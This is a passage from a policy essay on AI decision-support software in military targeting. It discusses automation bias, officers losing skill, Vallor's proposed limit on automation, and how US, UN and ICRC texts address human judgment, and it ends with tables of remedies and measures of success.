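For recruits, the army could delay the software until they can judge files by hand, or give them a training version that offers hints. Maier and colleagues describe a field experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted access to a chatbot later did worse in a mathematics exam. A version that held back full answers prevented the loss. Nobody knows how many files a recruit needs to assess before using the full system, so the army could retest recruits every few months and introduce the software once their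 unaided scores stop improving.

Retesting can show who needs more practice, but it does not restore a skill. The files must be new each time, or officers will learn the test. The army also has to decide beforehand what it will do about a poor score, because a commander who is short of staff will be tempted to send the officer back to work.

### Simulators and Vallor's limit on automation

Much of this practice would take place in simulators, despite Vallor's doubts about their realism and moral gravity. A recruit who knows that nobody will die may judge an exercise correctly and still freeze, or obey a bad order, in a real command post. Vallor's doubts apply less to other parts of the skill. A simulator can show a recruit hundreds of houses and correct her each time she fails to notice the children, which real operations could teach only through deaths. An army could test Vallor's objection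 by checking whether simulator scores predict how well officers later handle real files.

Vallor also considers moving the moral skill to the engineers who program the systems. But she asks how they would acquire it, since she doesn't think textbooks and legal briefs can replace practice. Hovd would object less to this move.

She herself prefers to automate only where human judgment is consistently and gravely inadequate and leads to morally intolerable error. Elsewhere, soldiers would keep making the decisions and the army would expect them to make them well. She admits that abandoning automation might be ideal, but doubts that armies would give up something so useful.

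Intercepting incoming missiles is an easy case for Vallor's rule because people are often too slow. The strike on the house is harder. Officers who wrongly approve 10% of bad strikes make grave errors, but Vallor doesn't say how often people must fail before their judgment is *consistently* inadequate. The rule should also require that the machine do better, since software can be even worse than people at a task they do badly.

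The rule's most serious weakness is that automation can make it easier to satisfy. Suppose an army automates most targeting and its officers' judgment declines until it is gravely inadequate. The rule would then permit the army to automate the rest. To prevent this, the army should compare the machine with people who have kept practising rather than those deskilled by automation.

### When better software weakens the check

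More accurate software reduces the number of mistakes that reach the officer, but it may also lead her to check less and give her less practice in catching errors. Consider two invented systems, each making 1,000 recommendations to strike:

| | Older software | Newer software |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 20 |
| Share of them that officers catch | 60% | 20% |
| Wrongful approvals | 40 | 16 |
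| Wrongful approvals in an unfamiliar city, where either system is wrong 200 times | 80 | 160 |

The officers with the newer software are much worse at catching errors, yet they approve fewer than half as many wrongful strikes in ordinary conditions. Keeping the older system to preserve their vigilance would lead to 24 more wrongful approvals per 1,000 recommendations in those conditions. In the unfamiliar city, the newer software leads to 80 more per 1,000 than the older one. With these figures, the newer software is the better choice overall unless more than about 23% of recommendations concern places like that city.

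The army can also adopt the newer software and spend some of the time it saves on unaided practice. If the practice raised the officers' catch rate to 50%, wrongful approvals would fall to 10 in ordinary conditions and 100 in the unfamiliar city, so the upgrade is not a reason to skip practice.

### What current rules require

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, the source of the American requirement for "appropriate levels" of human judgment, also calls for realistic testing, operator training and interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. These measures could reduce deference. But Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, not software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets, so it would not cover the system in the command post. They want the Pentagon to close this gap. Their memo lists deskilling as a risk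 separate from automation bias, but they recommend training people about the systems' failures and do not recommend unaided practice.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US State Department published in November 2023, is voluntary but broader, covering decision-support systems as well as weapons. It says states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias, and that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses.

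At the United Nations, a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) worked on a possible instrument under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, says that states *should* take measures against automation bias but *must* ensure individual accountability. It adds that responsibility cannot pass to machines, and asks for training, understandable interfaces and internal investigations. It also says that a human should assess the legal obligations, with "due regard for ethical considerations", but no clause asks states to keep that human capable of judging without the machine.

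The text applies only to autonomous weapons, but Blanchard and Bruun associate automation bias mainly with decision-support systems, which give people many more recommendations to defer to. They say policymakers could add these systems to the talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or adopt no special approach. They don't favour any of these options, but the last would leave the officer's software outside these UN rules.

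The December wording was not final, and its clause on automation bias is a poor guide to what states finally accepted. During the last session, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to keep the references to preventing and mitigating bias. The group's chair later told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026 (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*). He said that the report covers human judgment and control, risk reduction, responsibility and accountability, but he did not mention automation bias by name. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs were gone. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the report as significantly watered down.

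In November the convention's review conference decided only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia had rejected the word "negotiate". According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be binding.

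| Text | Deference | Moral distance | Responsibility | Preserving unaided judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Indirectly, through training, testing and interfaces | Not named | Duties of care for those who authorise or operate weapons | Not required |
| Political Declaration | Names automation bias | Not named | Senior oversight of high-consequence uses | Not required |
| UN rolling text, December 2025 | Names automation bias | Not named; asks for regard to ethical considerations | Individual accountability, chain of command, investigations | Not required |

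Limits on autonomous weapons could preserve some practice in moral judgment even if they were written for another purpose. In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and allowing the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) defends these limits as protection for civilians and for soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The limits would also leave people to decide whether to attack other people, which is the judgment Vallor most wants soldiers to practise. But officers could still make that decision by approving whatever a decision-support system recommended.

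### Matching remedies to signs of success

An army can measure most of the signs below with tests like those in the worked study, and the rest from its own records.

| Remedy | Problem addressed | Problem left untouched | Possible harm | Sign that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing advice | Deference | Indifference to the victims | Slower decisions, token answers | Officers approve fewer wrongful strikes when the advice is wrong |
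| Calibration training | Deference and algorithm aversion | Quotas that leave no time to check | General distrust of the software | They override wrong advice more often, but not right advice |
| Displayed uncertainty and counter-evidence | Deference | Inability to weigh civilian deaths | Overload; silence taken as an all-clear | Errors also fall on files that the system failed to flag |
| Prompts to reflect | Deference | Evidence missing from the file | Routine answers | Reasons differ from file to file, and wrongful approvals fall |
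| Showing people and context | Moral distance | Unclear duties | Moral injury, less practice in noticing | Wrongful approvals fall, but justified ones and moral injury stay level |
| Slower approval | Haste that leaves no time for concern | Lack of concern itself | Missed targets, more dangerous later strikes | Officers use the time to open the evidence |
| Named authorisers | Diffusion of responsibility | Lack of skill | Scapegoating | Inquiries also reach the people who set quotas and thresholds |
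| Real power to refuse | Responsibility without control | Deference | Delay, unjustified refusals | Officers refuse bad strikes, and their careers don't suffer |
| Usable records | Failures to find out who was answerable | Gaps in which nobody is at fault | Defensive paperwork | Investigators can reconstruct what each person knew and could do |
| Designer and command liability | Blame that stops at the operator | The operator's own lack of skill | Less testing, hidden results | Developers and commanders report faults and fix them before a strike |
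| Unaided decisions with feedback | Loss of skill | Unclear responsibility | Less time for other files, errors on live strikes | Unaided scores match those of officers who work by hand |
| Early practice before automation | Failure to acquire skill | Loss of skill later in a career | Slower training | Recruits match hand-trained officers on unaided tests |
| Unaided re-testing | Undetected deskilling | The lack of practice that caused it | Teaching to the test | Poor scores lead to retraining, and scores on new files recover |
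| Limits on what is automated | Lost practice | Moral distance | More deaths where the machine judges better | Officers keep their skill without a rise in total wrongful strikes |
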